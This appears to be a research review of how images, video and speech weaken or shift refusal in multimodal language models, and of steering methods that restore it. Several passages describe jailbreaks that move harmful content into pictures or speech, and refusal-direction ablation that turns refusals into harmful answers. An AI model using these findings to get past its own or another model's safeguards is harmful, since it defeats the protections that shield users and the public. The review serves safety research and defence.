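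The opposite experiment keeps the picture the same and changes the typed words. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of prompts with the same unsafe image and underlying intent, only one of which used openly harmful wording. In Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the harmful wording moved the hidden states much further towards refusal, even though the two prompts remained close on a measure of the rest of their meaning. In these models, a picture with a mildly worded question evidently produces a weaker refusal signal than an explicit request does.

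### A blank image and the refusal threshold

A blank image contains no harmful content, so any effect it has on refusal must have another cause. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, added a plain white image to text requests that did not mention an image. They tested 17 open models in 22 settings, counting a model with its reasoning mode on and off as two settings. They used 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky, all from the OR-Bench benchmark.

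Using both sets allowed them to separate two quantities from signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no decisions. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The two quantities are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

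c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

The first, d′, measures how well the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests. The second, c, is the refusal threshold, and a lower value means that the model refuses more. The shift caused by an image is

shift = −(c with image − c with text only)

so a positive shift makes the model stricter and a negative one makes it looser. Zhang and colleagues also made a small adjustment to H and F to avoid infinite values at 0% and 100%.

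In a version of the model LLaVA-1.5 called Clean, the blank image reduced refusal of harmful requests from 61.8% to 29.3% and of harmless ones from 20.9% to 4.8%. The calculation is:

| | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.300 | −0.810 | 1.110 | 0.255 |
| Blank image | −0.545 | −1.665 | 1.120 | 1.105 |

The shift is −(1.105 − 0.255) = −0.85, while d′ hardly changes. On the z scale, the model separates harmful from harmless requests about as well as before and has only become less willing to refuse. A reader looking only at the percentages could wrongly conclude that it had become worse at telling them apart, because the gap between the two refusal rates shrinks from 41 to 24.5 points.

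In 17 of the 22 settings, the shift was clear, meaning its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. Ten of these became stricter and seven looser. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 40.0% of the harmless requests without an image and 74.1% with one. In 14 settings, refusal changed clearly on both harmful and harmless requests, always in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why some models become stricter and others looser. Architecture can't be the whole reason, since a differently fine-tuned version of LLaVA-1.5, called Mixed, had a shift of +0.48.

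Replacing the blank image with an ordinary photograph made little difference. Across the 22 settings, the shifts from one fixed photograph correlated at 0.97 with those from the blank image, and the correlation was 0.93 when the researchers rotated through 20 photographs. Changing the size or number of blank images never reversed the direction of a clear shift.

An image also makes the input longer, so the researchers tried neutral filler text with the same number of tokens. They completed this test for 15 of the settings where the image had clearly shifted the threshold. In nine, the filler had a much smaller effect than the image, and in two it had the opposite effect. In the other four, it moved the threshold at least about as far as the image did, so length could explain the shift. For LLaVA-1.5 Clean, the filler shifted the threshold by only −0.09.

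Reasoning changed the effect in some models but not in others. Five models in the table have a reasoning mode that can be switched on or off. For Qwen3-VL-8B and Kimi-VL, the comparison is between separately trained ordinary and thinking versions.

| Model | Shift without reasoning | Shift with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | −0.05 (not clear) | −0.64 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | −0.26 | +0.15 |
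| MiMo-VL-7B | −0.85 | −0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.11 (not clear) | −0.08 (not clear) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −0.12 (not clear) | +0.03 (not clear) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.52 | −0.54 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | +0.64 | +0.76 |

A blank image makes the ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B stricter and the thinking version looser by almost the same amount. Reasoning doesn't affect the shift consistently, so a developer can't predict a reasoning model's shift from tests of the same model without reasoning.

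### Does refusal depend mainly on the text?

Zhang and colleagues say their results show that Li and colleagues' conclusion is incorrect. The choice of requests may explain the disagreement. Li and colleagues kept a harmful request only if at least eight of their ten models refused it as plain text, so the average refusal rate without an image had to be at least 80%. It was about 93%, and a model that already refuses nearly everything has little room to become stricter. Zhang and colleagues' harmless set contains many borderline requests that a model might refuse or answer.

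This choice matters because of the shape of the normal curve. A positive shift of 0.5 raises a refusal rate from 50% to 69%, but from 97% to only 99%. The same change in the threshold therefore changes the refusal rate a lot for borderline requests and very little for clearly harmful ones.

Several models appear in both studies, so we can check this. The table shows refusal rates without an image and then with a blank one. Zhang and colleagues' figures for InternVL3.5-8B are with reasoning off.

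| Model | Li and colleagues, harmful | Zhang and colleagues, harmful | Zhang and colleagues, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% → 95.6% | 90.1% → 96.8% | 40.0% → 74.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% → 98.5% | 96.9% → 98.5% | 50.3% → 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% → 97.0% | 97.1% → 97.9% | 40.6% → 42.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% → 91.2% | 95.4% → 89.6% | 31.5% → 27.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% → 98.3% | 99.2% → 99.1% | 87.4% → 83.9% |
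| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning | 98.5% → 98.3% | 95.8% → 95.3% | 57.6% → 52.2% |

The two studies largely agree on harmful requests, where the change caused by the blank image differs between them by less than 5 points in every row. The large effects in Qwen3-VL-2B and 8B appear mainly on harmless requests that sound risky, which Li and colleagues did not use. The choice of requests therefore explains most of the disagreement for these two models.

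It doesn't explain the models whose refusal rates fell sharply. MiMo-VL without reasoning refused 93.9% of harmful requests as text, about as many as the models in Li and colleagues' study, but only 69.6% with a blank image, so a high starting rate doesn't prevent a large drop. Li and colleagues did not test MiMo-VL or the other models whose refusal of harmful requests fell by more than 15 points, so the choice of models also matters.

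Li and colleagues' data also show signs of the effect that Zhang and colleagues describe. Adding an ordinary photograph to a harmless question raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate from 6.1% to 37.1%, nearly as high as the 41.6% with a harmful scene. Gemma-4-31B refused slightly more often with the ordinary photograph than with the harmful scene. Some of these refusals may not have been about safety, since a model could also decline to answer because the picture is unrelated to the question.

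The dispute is partly about the word "primarily" in Li and colleagues' conclusion. Without an image, their models refused harmful queries 78 to 97 percentage points more often than harmless ones. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the largest effect of a blank image was 34 points. Text can therefore have the larger influence while images still matter a good deal. But the comparison depends on the requests. In LLaVA-1.5 Clean, the difference between Zhang and colleagues' harmful and borderline harmless requests was 41 points as text, not much more than the 32.5-point effect of a blank image on the harmful ones.

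### Jailbreaks and unequal refusal rates

Some jailbreaks move harmful content from typed text into a picture. If the picture succeeds where the typed version fails, the cause could be weaker recognition of harm or a separate mechanism, as with any gap in refusal rates. Another possible cause is that adding any image makes the model less likely to refuse, so Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing every image attack with a blank-image baseline.

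Yu and colleagues had no such baseline, but the z scale gives a rough idea of how much one could matter. The rise in Qwen2.5-Omni's attack success from 1.8% to 51.2% is a change of about 2.1 on that scale. The largest shift that Zhang and colleagues found was 0.95, which would raise 1.8% only to about 13%. This is only an estimate, because the two studies used different models and an answer that isn't a refusal need not be harmful. Even so, the mere presence of an image probably explains a small part of the rise. Most of it probably comes from moving the harmful phrase into the picture, either because the model recognises the harm less well or because it handles such content through another mechanism.

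Jailbreaks that work in several forms are also ambiguous evidence of a shared mechanism, because two separate mechanisms could have similar weaknesses. Wang and colleagues found that attacks spread over several turns of conversation reduced refusals in both text and speech, although text refusals fell further. An attack tuned closely to one form that also worked unchanged in another would be stronger evidence. An attack tuned to the details of one mechanism is unlikely to defeat an unrelated one by chance.

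A model's safety behaviour can also change when the kind of input stays the same. Wang and colleagues tested speech in which a harmless request partly covered a harmful one. In every model, at least 46.8% of the unsafe replies concerned harmful requests that the model had handled safely when it heard them alone. Both versions were speech, so separate mechanisms for text and speech cannot explain the difference.

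Measuring the threshold separately from d′ narrows the possibilities but doesn't show which stage of refusal changed. Suppose a model refuses when its internal signal of harm exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold by 0.5 produces the same refusals as adding 0.5 to the signal for every request. A blank image could therefore move the threshold, or it could make every request look slightly more or less harmful to the model. Zhang and colleagues needed tests of the model's internals to argue that the image affects the final decision.

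A model can recognise a text prompt as harmful and still comply with it. Gemini 3 Flash identified 78.4% of English text jailbreak prompts as unsafe and refused only 17.4% of them. So if a model correctly calls a picture dangerous but helps with it anyway, that doesn't show that its refusal mechanism excludes pictures. Unequal refusal rates would be good evidence of separate mechanisms only if the signal of harm reached the decision stage equally strongly from text, images and speech, and researchers can check that only by measuring or changing hidden states.

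## Steering with refusal directions taken from text

Researchers can look for a shared decision stage by computing a refusal direction from typed requests and adding it while a model processes a picture. D'Incà and colleagues tried this with images and video. Their first attempt made models refuse harmful pictures, but also many safe ones.

### A first test with pictures

D'Incà and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each layer of a vision-language model from 100 harmful and 100 harmless typed requests, without pictures. They then amplified whatever projection a hidden state already had on this direction:

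h′ = h + a(h·r̂)r̂

With a = 1, a projection of 3 becomes 6 and a projection of −3 becomes −6. The method should therefore push an input further towards refusal if it already leans that way, and further towards an answer if it doesn't.

The test used Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Gemma 3 4B, which had to describe safe and unsafe images from the ViSU dataset. With a = 1, steering at almost any single layer made the models refuse more unsafe images than safe ones, so the text direction evidently keeps some of its effect on images.

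But steering at the layers that produced the most refusals of unsafe images often made the models refuse many safe ones too. Steering at layer 10 made Gemma 3 refuse 96.4% of the safe images. Stronger steering increased refusals of both safe and unsafe images in Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, and in Gemma 3 safety was already getting worse at a strength of a = 2.

### Why safe pictures lean towards refusal

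The researchers found that safe and unsafe images both had large positive projections on the refusal direction in Gemma 3. They measured the average cosine similarity between the direction and the hidden states of unsafe images, and subtracted the same average for safe images. The difference was close to zero in Gemma 3 and only slightly higher in the other two models. They concluded that every image adds a common component to the hidden state, and that this component points partly along the refusal direction.

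Part of the problem may come from the formula rather than from images. The formula treats a projection of zero as the dividing line between refusing and answering, but the way the direction is calculated doesn't guarantee that the line falls there. In the background section's example, the average projection on the refusal direction is 6.4 for refused requests and 1.4 for answered ones. Both are positive, so amplification would push even the typical answered request towards refusal.

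*Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* reports that images shift hidden states the other way, towards "safer". It compares inputs that include an image with their text-only counterparts, whereas D'Incà and colleagues measured how images align with the direction itself, so both findings could be true of the same model.

To correct the dividing line, D'Incà and colleagues gave the model randomly coloured images, which have no meaningful content, and averaged the resulting hidden states. They then subtracted this neutral average from the hidden state of each new input, a step they call re-centring. Suppose that a safe image has a projection of 6, an unsafe image 8 and the neutral average 7:

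| | Original projection | Doubled without re-centring | Re-centred projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe image | 6 | 12 | −1 |
| Unsafe image | 8 | 16 | +1 |

If the model refuses whenever the projection exceeds 10, doubling the original values makes it refuse both images. After re-centring, the two images' values have opposite signs.

The two images are still only 2 apart, so re-centring adds no information about harm. D'Incà and colleagues report that their separation score rose after re-centring, but that score uses cosine similarity, which also depends on the length of the hidden states. Re-centring shortens them by subtracting a large common component, which probably explains much of the rise. It does provide a usable zero point without needing harmful pictures for calibration.

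### The gate and the size of the push

The finished method, Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS), steers only inputs that lie on the refusal side of this zero point. If c is the re-centred hidden state, the method computes

s = max(0, c·r̂) r̂

In the example, the max function makes s zero for the safe image, so the method leaves that image alone. For the unsafe image, s is r̂.

The strength depends on d, the distance from c to the nearer of two text averages, one for refused requests and one for answered requests. The method sets a = d/‖s‖, where ‖s‖ is the length of s, and then computes

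h′ = h + a·s

When the gate is open, this is the same as adding d·r̂, so if d = 5, the method adds 5 to the projection of the unsafe image. The researchers chose this limit to keep the hidden state in the region that typed requests occupy. It also means they don't have to tune the strength for each model.

The length of the push doesn't depend on how far the image's re-centred projection is above zero. If a safe image with a projection of 0.1 and an unsafe one with a projection of 1 were the same distance from the text averages, they would get the same push. This may partly explain why models still refuse some safe images under MARS.

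The method also has to choose a layer, and it steers only at the one with the highest score. It scores each layer using typed requests and the neutral average. A layer scores higher if its direction agrees with one computed from a second set of requests and if harmful and harmless requests separate clearly there. When steered at all layers instead, Gemma 3 and Molmo2 refused fewer than 1% of unsafe images and scored lower on MMMU-Pro, the test of college-level questions with pictures.

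### Results on five models

The table shows results before and after MARS. Gemma 3 was not part of the video test.

| Model | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused | Unsafe videos refused | MMMU-Pro score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | – | 26.5% → 26.6% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 28.8% → 69.2% | 34.8% → 34.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 4.7% → 11.9% | 36.5% → 36.5% |
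| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 28.8% → 88.2% | 39.3% → 39.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 26.2% → 78.2% | 35.6% → 24.5% |

The video test pairs unsafe videos with prompts that sound harmless, such as one asking how to replicate what is done to a cat in the video. Steering raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate by 59.4 percentage points, although the researchers computed the direction without using any video.

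Re-centring mattered most in Molmo2, which refused 99.2% of safe images without it. In Qwen3-VL, omitting it raised refusals of safe images only to 14.8% and refusals of unsafe ones to 97.9%, so the text direction distinguished safe from unsafe images fairly well even without re-centring. Eight coloured images gave nearly the same results as 128.

InternVL3.5 improved greatly on images but very little on video. D'Incà and colleagues note that its refusal rate on video rose 2.5 times, much as in the other models, but it still failed to refuse 88% of the videos. They also tested SASA, which trains a classifier on hidden states using multimodal examples and replaces answers classified as unsafe with a refusal. SASA raised InternVL3.5's refusal rate on the same videos to 76.9%. The model's hidden states therefore seem to have contained information about the harm that the text direction mostly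 missed, as expected if the model recognises harm in video differently from harm in text. The classifier may also have relied on other features of the test, because its training data included jailbreaks.

Qwen3.5 lost 11.1 points on MMMU-Pro and 12.6 on the related MMMU test, where the loss was about a quarter of its original score. This is a large drop, and D'Incà and colleagues understate it by calling the effect modest over-refusal. Li and colleagues class Qwen3.5 as a native model, but one example is not enough to show that native training caused the drop.

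The refusal rates count replies that contain stock refusal phrases, so they can overstate safety. On HADES, a set of harmful images with written cues, 88.3% of InternVL3.5's steered replies contained a refusal phrase, but a separate safety model classified only 79.8% of the steered replies as safe. At least 8.5% of the steered replies therefore contained a refusal phrase but were classified as unsafe.

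The method also had some effect on LLaVA-1.5, a 13-billion-parameter model that refused only 33 of the 100 harmful typed requests. A direction computed from those 33 refusals raised its refusal rate by 28.1 points on ViSU's unsafe images and by 32.1 on HADES.

### Which directions work for speech

Two studies seem to disagree about whether refusal directions can be derived from speech. In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) computed three kinds of vector for Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio. They used harmful questions in synthetic speech, such as how to make a fake bank statement, and similar harmless ones, such as how to obtain an official statement. A typed instruction told the model to give detailed steps. The table shows the attack success rate on harmful spoken questions after they added each vector.

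| Vector added | Qwen2-Audio | Kimi-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 15.6% |
| Harmless speech minus harmful speech | 84.0% | 72.4% |
| Refused minus answered harmful speech | 90.8% | 30.7% |
| With a typed refusal sentence minus without it | 10.8% | 10.0% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that hidden states from speech are unsuitable for safety steering and that the signal should come from text. The result from the first speech vector doesn't support this, because that vector points from harmful to harmless, the reverse of the usual refusal direction. Adding it makes a harmful request look more like a harmless one, so we would expect a higher attack success rate if the speech direction worked normally.

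The second speech vector does point from answering towards refusing, and it also made both models less safe, which is better evidence of a problem with speech. But the questions a model refuses may differ in topic from those it answers, and a vector computed from at most 100 questions could easily reflect this difference.

To make the vector that worked, the researchers kept the same spoken questions and added "I cannot assist with that." to the typed instruction, so the vector captures the effect of refusal words on the model. It probably has more to do with deciding on or producing a refusal than with recognising harm. Its success shows that these later stages respond to a signal created with text even when the harmful content is spoken. The researchers also removed from the vector the ten main directions along which the model's hidden states for harmless spoken questions vary. Without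 this step, the vector stopped harmful answers about as well but led to more refusals of harmless questions.

### Removing the refusal direction from audio models

In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) subtracted in the usual order and got different results. They used 588 pairs of harmful and harmless requests in synthetic speech. They computed the direction from some categories of harm and tested it on four others, including fraud and hacking.

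Their measure resembles Arditi and colleagues' refusal score:

G = log(R / C)

R is the total probability that the reply starts with a typical refusal token, such as "I'm", and C is the same total for tokens that typically start an answer, such as "Sure". In Qwen2.5-Omni, the average G on harmful speech was 6.85, so a refusal opening was roughly 940 times as likely as a compliant one. Ablating the speech direction at layer 16 alone lowered G by 7.10, to −0.25. Adding the direction to harmless speech raised G by 7.24. A direction taken from speech can therefore both raise and lower G, contrary to what Lin and colleagues concluded about speech in general, although the two studies used different models.

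The effect depended strongly on where in the model the researchers intervened:

| Where they ablated the direction in Qwen2.5-Omni | Change in G |
|---|---|
| Projector between audio encoder and backbone | −0.013 |
| Layer 8 of 28 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

Random directions changed G by at most 0.02. At the projector, removing 16 dimensions together lowered G by only 0.14. G still depends on the audio input, since replacing the encoder's output with zeros lowered it by 4.7 in a test on 16 clips. The projector may carry the relevant information in a form that no small set of directions captures.

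At layer 8, the direction separated harmful from harmless speech almost perfectly, but ablating it at that layer alone had about one seventieth of the effect of ablation at layer 16. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence of a cause. Later layers may have restored what the researchers removed. Ablating the directions at layers 8 to 15 together lowered G by 6.01, but ablation at layer 15 alone has a large effect and may account for much of this drop.

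Foo and Lee also computed a direction from the same requests given to the backbone as text. Ablating this text direction while Qwen2.5-Omni processed speech had 99% of the effect of ablating the speech direction. Ablating the speech direction while the model processed text had 73% of the effect of ablating the text direction. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.76. These ablations are the two-way test described in the background section, and they are the best evidence here that speech and text share a part of the model that refusal depends on. The speech direction's weaker effect on text could mean that it contains more that is unrelated to refusal.

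Every spoken request was a word-for-word reading of a typed one, so the model may turn speech into something like an internal transcript and then process it as text. The transfer doesn't depend entirely on identical wording, since a direction computed from other pairs kept 75% of its effect on 47 paraphrased requests. But an internal transcript would make transfer to speech much easier than transfer to photographs, which have no transcript.

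The harmful and harmless requests also differed in form, since the harmful ones were natural commands and the harmless ones came from templates. When the researchers recomputed the direction using naturally written harmless requests, ablation at layer 16 lowered G by only 1.79. About three quarters of the original effect may therefore reflect the form of the requests and not only their harm. The new effect was still far larger than the 0.03 at layer 8.

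In all five audio models, ablation had far more effect in the backbone than at the audio interface. But the change in G didn't always lead to harmful answers:

| Model | G before ablation | Change in G | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 2.97 | −4.22 | 24% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
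| DeSTA2.5 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 started with higher values, and subtracting the change leaves them at about 5.4 and 2.2, still in favour of refusal. These figures are rough because the starting values and the changes come from separate runs. The figure for Audio Flamingo 3 is also less reliable, because the researchers computed and tested its direction on the same requests.

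DeSTA2.5's language model is an unchanged text model that receives a transcript along with the audio features, so its refusals of speech almost certainly use the text model's refusal mechanism. Yet ablating one direction at one layer produced no harmful answers. The same result in another model would therefore not be good evidence of a separate mechanism for speech.

### Refusals that are not about harm

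Some studies that steer models to refuse for other reasons bear on how much a picture contributes. In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) taught vision-language models to refuse off-topic questions, which in one case meant any question that wasn't about biology. To get a strong refusal signal, they appended a fixed reply such as "Sorry," to off-topic questions and measured how this changed the hidden states. They then trained a small network to make similar changes only when a question was off-topic. With this network, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 95.0% of off-topic questions and 0.5% of biology questions.

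Yang and colleagues argue that when steering acts on text tokens late in the input, the image contributes only weakly to refusal. They give this as a reason for their design but did not measure how much images contribute in an unsteered model. To address the problem, they added a training term that rewards the network for changing hidden states in the way that off-topic images alone would. When they tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on images with blank text, refusal scores were lower if they had trained the network without this term.

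That result supports the narrower claim that this kind of steering makes little use of the image unless training encourages it. The typed question usually reveals the school subject, so the picture may have added little useful information. The result may not extend to harmful requests whose meaning depends on a photograph.

In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) studied harmless questions about images that don't contain enough information to answer them. Without special instructions, three vision-language models refused between 14% and 35% of the questions. The researchers computed a direction from each model's hidden states, using both questions it naturally refused and questions it naturally answered, all with images. They then added the direction at one layer while the model responded to 900 new questions, with either no instruction about refusing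 or one of three instructions placed before or after the question.

The text-derived direction increased refusals in all 21 combinations of model and condition, by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points. To test whether any disturbance would do this, Suresh and colleagues compared it with a random direction of the same length and with a direction recomputed after shuffling the labels "refused" and "answered" within each category of question. The real direction raised refusals by 4.9 to 11.9 points more than these controls in the two conditions where they made this comparison. None of the steered models refused any of 704 requests to describe an image, and their MMMU scores changed by less than half a point.

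This direction comes from questions with images, so its success doesn't show that a direction taken from text would work here. A direction taken from harmful typed requests might not help much, since the results of Joad and colleagues suggest that safety refusals and other refusals overlap only partly in text models. With the direction from Suresh and colleagues, at most 1.1% of questions changed from an answer to a safety refusal. In some conditions most of the new refusals cited missing evidence, but in others fewer than half did.

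### Do pictures normally trigger refusal in this way?

A text direction can drive the decision to refuse a picture, but pictures may not normally produce that signal. Suresh and colleagues make the same reservation about their own direction. Suppose that a model refuses whenever the projection on the text direction exceeds 5, and that a harmful picture raises the projection only to 2. Adding 4 makes the model refuse. Now suppose that a second model has the same threshold, but pictures don't affect its projection and it refuses some of them through a separate mechanism. Adding 6 makes this model refuse too, so successful steering doesn't show whether pictures normally affect the projection.

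The gate in MARS provides some further evidence. It opens only if an image's hidden state lies further along the text direction than the neutral average. With MARS, Qwen3-VL refused 78.5% of unsafe images and 2.2% of safe ones, so unsafe images must have moved the hidden state along this direction more often or further than safe ones did. This is more like the first model in the example. But the gate is used as a probe here, and it could be detecting some other difference between the two sets of images. Even if it does detect harm, the unsteered model may make little use of that information. It refused only 14.2% of the same unsafe images, though refusing to describe an image isn't always the right response.

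Typed words normally seem to supply much of the missing signal. D'Incà and colleagues showed models the HADES images with either an openly harmful typed request or a neutral instruction to explain how to perform the activity in the picture:

| Model | Harmful request | Neutral instruction | Neutral instruction with MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 85.7% | 17.9% | 59.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 76.6% | 16.7% | 88.3% |
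| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.7% | 62.0% | 98.3% |

The pictures were the same in each column, so the models were able to refuse these inputs but often didn't when the harm was mainly in the picture. Adding the text direction fully restored refusal in two models and partly restored it in Gemma 3. This fits a shared decision stage that receives too weak a signal from pictures. *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) describes a similar weakness in models that take several kinds of input, where the refusal signal fades in the middle layers.

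*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) holds that a direction reliably controls a behaviour only if adding it induces the behaviour and ablating it suppresses the behaviour. Foo and Lee tested both for speech. D'Incà and colleagues tested only addition for images and video, so their results don't show whether Qwen3-VL's refusals of 62% of HADES inputs with a neutral instruction depended on the text direction.

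## How an image changes the internal state

Adding a direction derived from text can make a model refuse a harmful picture, which suggests that pictures normally give the decision stage too weak a signal. To find out why, researchers have compared hidden states with and without an image. They disagree about whether an image keeps the model from recognising harm or from acting on harm it has recognised.

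### Early models that refused captions but not pictures

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, compared pictures with written descriptions of the same things. They collected 20,531 images of guns, knives, alcohol, cigarettes, insulting gestures, blood and pornography, and had a vision-language model write a caption for each. They then asked three models to describe the harmful content of either the image or the caption. They also gave the captions to the text model that each of the three was built on. The table shows the share of gun inputs that did not lead to a harmful answer, as judged by another language model.

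| Model | Original text model, caption | Vision-language model, caption | Vision-language model, image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 52.46% | 51.94% | 1.95% |
| InstructBLIP | 39.45% | 39.27% | 0.75% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 86.42% | 86.90% | 5.72% |

The models remained almost as safe on text after learning to process images, but this safety did not extend to images. No model scored above 5.72% on images in any category. Not all of these low scores are serious failures, since describing a picture of a cigarette poses little danger, but the models were far more careful when given the same content as a caption.

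To find where text refusals arise, Xu and colleagues used the model's output stage, which normally converts the last layer's hidden state into a probability for each possible next word. They applied it to every layer and measured how much each word had gained since the layer before:

D = log(P at this layer / P at the previous layer)

If the probability of "sorry" rises from 0.01% to 1%, D is log 100, or about 4.6. The researchers defined the start of refusal as the first layer where a word such as "sorry" gains more than any other. That layer is where refusal becomes visible in the predicted wording, but earlier layers could already have determined it. The researchers had also told the models to begin with "Sorry but I cannot" if the input was harmful, so the layers they identified may partly reflect that instruction.

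They then masked attention to the harmful words in a caption, five layers at a time. Safety fell most when the masked layers covered the ones they had identified. Text refusal therefore depends on information that these layers take from the harmful words.

For pictures, Xu and colleagues added the average hidden state of the matching caption to every image token. This made the models much safer on images, especially at the same layers. The backbone can evidently refuse while processing a picture if it also receives the harmful content as a text representation. They conclude that image states are too poorly aligned with text states for these layers to assess the harm. The experiment supports the explanation that the models fail to recognise harm in images, but it does more than correct the alignment, because the caption's hidden state also adds a description of the harm.

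Their training method, Text-Guided Alignment (TGA), tries to bring image states closer to text states. For each training image, it uses a caption and a related text retrieved from a database. Let I, C and R be the average hidden states of the image, the caption and the retrieved text at one layer. TGA adds this loss at every layer to the usual training loss:

loss = −cos(I, C) + log(1 + e^(cos(R, C) − cos(I, C)))

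The first term falls as the image and caption become more similar. The second is larger when the retrieved text is more similar to the caption than the image is. If cos(R, C) is 0.4, raising cos(I, C) from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers the loss from 0.44 to about 0.

With TGA, a model built on the same text model as LLaVA-1.6 avoided harmful answers on 30.83% of gun images and 9.48% of bloody ones, compared with 1.95% and 0.56% for LLaVA-1.6. Its scores on general image tests were similar to those of other models. The researchers used no safety training on images, but their database of 1.158 million texts included 5,000 harmful ones. Some of the gain may therefore have come from harmful retrieved text that accompanied the picture. Without retrieved text, the model was still safer than LLaVA-1.5, so not all of the gain can have come from that text.

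Newer models refuse many harmful images. For example, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 62% of the HADES pictures that D'Incà and colleagues showed it with a neutral instruction. Xu and colleagues found near-total failure in an earlier generation of models. The improvement still leaves open how an image changes the hidden states.

### Text and images in different regions

In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues propose that images move hidden states out of the region in which the backbone learned to refuse. They tested three models on 1,110 harmful typed requests, each with a harmless photograph that the model didn't need in order to answer. They also added noise to the photograph, replaced it with a blank image or a caption, or left it out.

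To see how the hidden states differed, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Inputs with and without images formed clearly separate groups. Their correction, called CMRM, measures the difference that a meaningless image makes and reverses it:

h′ = h + a(h_text − h_blank)

Here h is the state for the full input, h_text for the request alone, and h_blank for the request with a meaningless image. The table gives the share of unsafe answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B when the researchers computed the correction separately for each request.

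| Input | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Request with photograph | 61.53% | 3.15% |
| Request with blank image | 56.87% | 1.24% |
| Request with noisy photograph | 57.21% | 1.46% |
| Request with caption | 5.52% | – |
| Request alone | 1.91% | – |

The result for photographs is more informative than the result for blank images. If the input image is the same blank one used to measure the difference, then h equals h_blank, and at full strength (a = 1) the formula gives h_text. The correction has restored the text-only state, so it is unsurprising that the model refuses again. With a photograph, the corrected state keeps whatever the photograph adds beyond the effect of a blank image.

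The separate regions don't by themselves explain the lost refusals. Any image moves the hidden state, and a model could have separate regions for text and images and still refuse equally well in both. The effect of adding a photograph was also much smaller on a second set of requests, made up of jailbreak prompts, where LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 21.52% with a photograph and 12.73% without one.

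### Does an image make a request look safer?

*Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* describes the shift more specifically, as a movement of hidden states towards those of safe requests. The researchers studied LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B with inputs whose harm was mainly in the picture. A typical input asked how to make "this product" and showed a bomb. The text version kept the question and replaced the picture with a caption.

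Probes trained and tested on the text versions distinguished safe from unsafe inputs with about 90% accuracy in the middle layers. Probes trained and tested on the image versions reached only about 65%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The text probes, when applied to image inputs, classified about 95% of the safe inputs as safe, but also about 70% of the unsafe ones.

The researchers then computed a "safe" direction from text alone by subtracting the average state on unsafe inputs from the average on safe ones. The shift caused by replacing the caption with the picture had a cosine similarity with this direction above 0.7 for image inputs that produced harmful answers, and below 0.2 for those that did not. Even blank images moved the states somewhat towards the safe side.

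Their fix, ShiftDC, removes only the part of the shift that lies along the safe direction. Suppose the caption version of a request has a projection of −4 on that direction and the picture version has +1. The picture has added 5, so ShiftDC subtracts 5 and the projection returns to −4. On pictures containing harmful words, ShiftDC lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate from 69.3% to 39.7%, while the model's score on MM-Vet, a test of general skill with images, barely changed.

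ShiftDC first has the model write a caption for the picture. It then adjusts the hidden state of the picture version so that its projection on the safe direction always equals that of the caption version, as the example shows. Like the experiment by Xu and colleagues, this shows that the backbone can use a text signal of harm while processing a picture.

The safe direction is also ambiguous. Text models refuse most unsafe requests and answer safe ones, so the difference between the two averages mixes recognition of harm with the decision to refuse. A shift along this direction could mean that the model recognises less harm in the request, or only that it is less likely to refuse. The low accuracy of the probes trained on image inputs is better evidence of poor recognition, since they could have used any direction in the hidden states.

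### Harm that the model recognises but does not refuse

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They added a related picture to requests whose typed text was still openly harmful, such as one for help hacking into personal devices. In their view, the model recognises the harm, but the image moves the model into a distinct "jailbreak state" in which it doesn't refuse.

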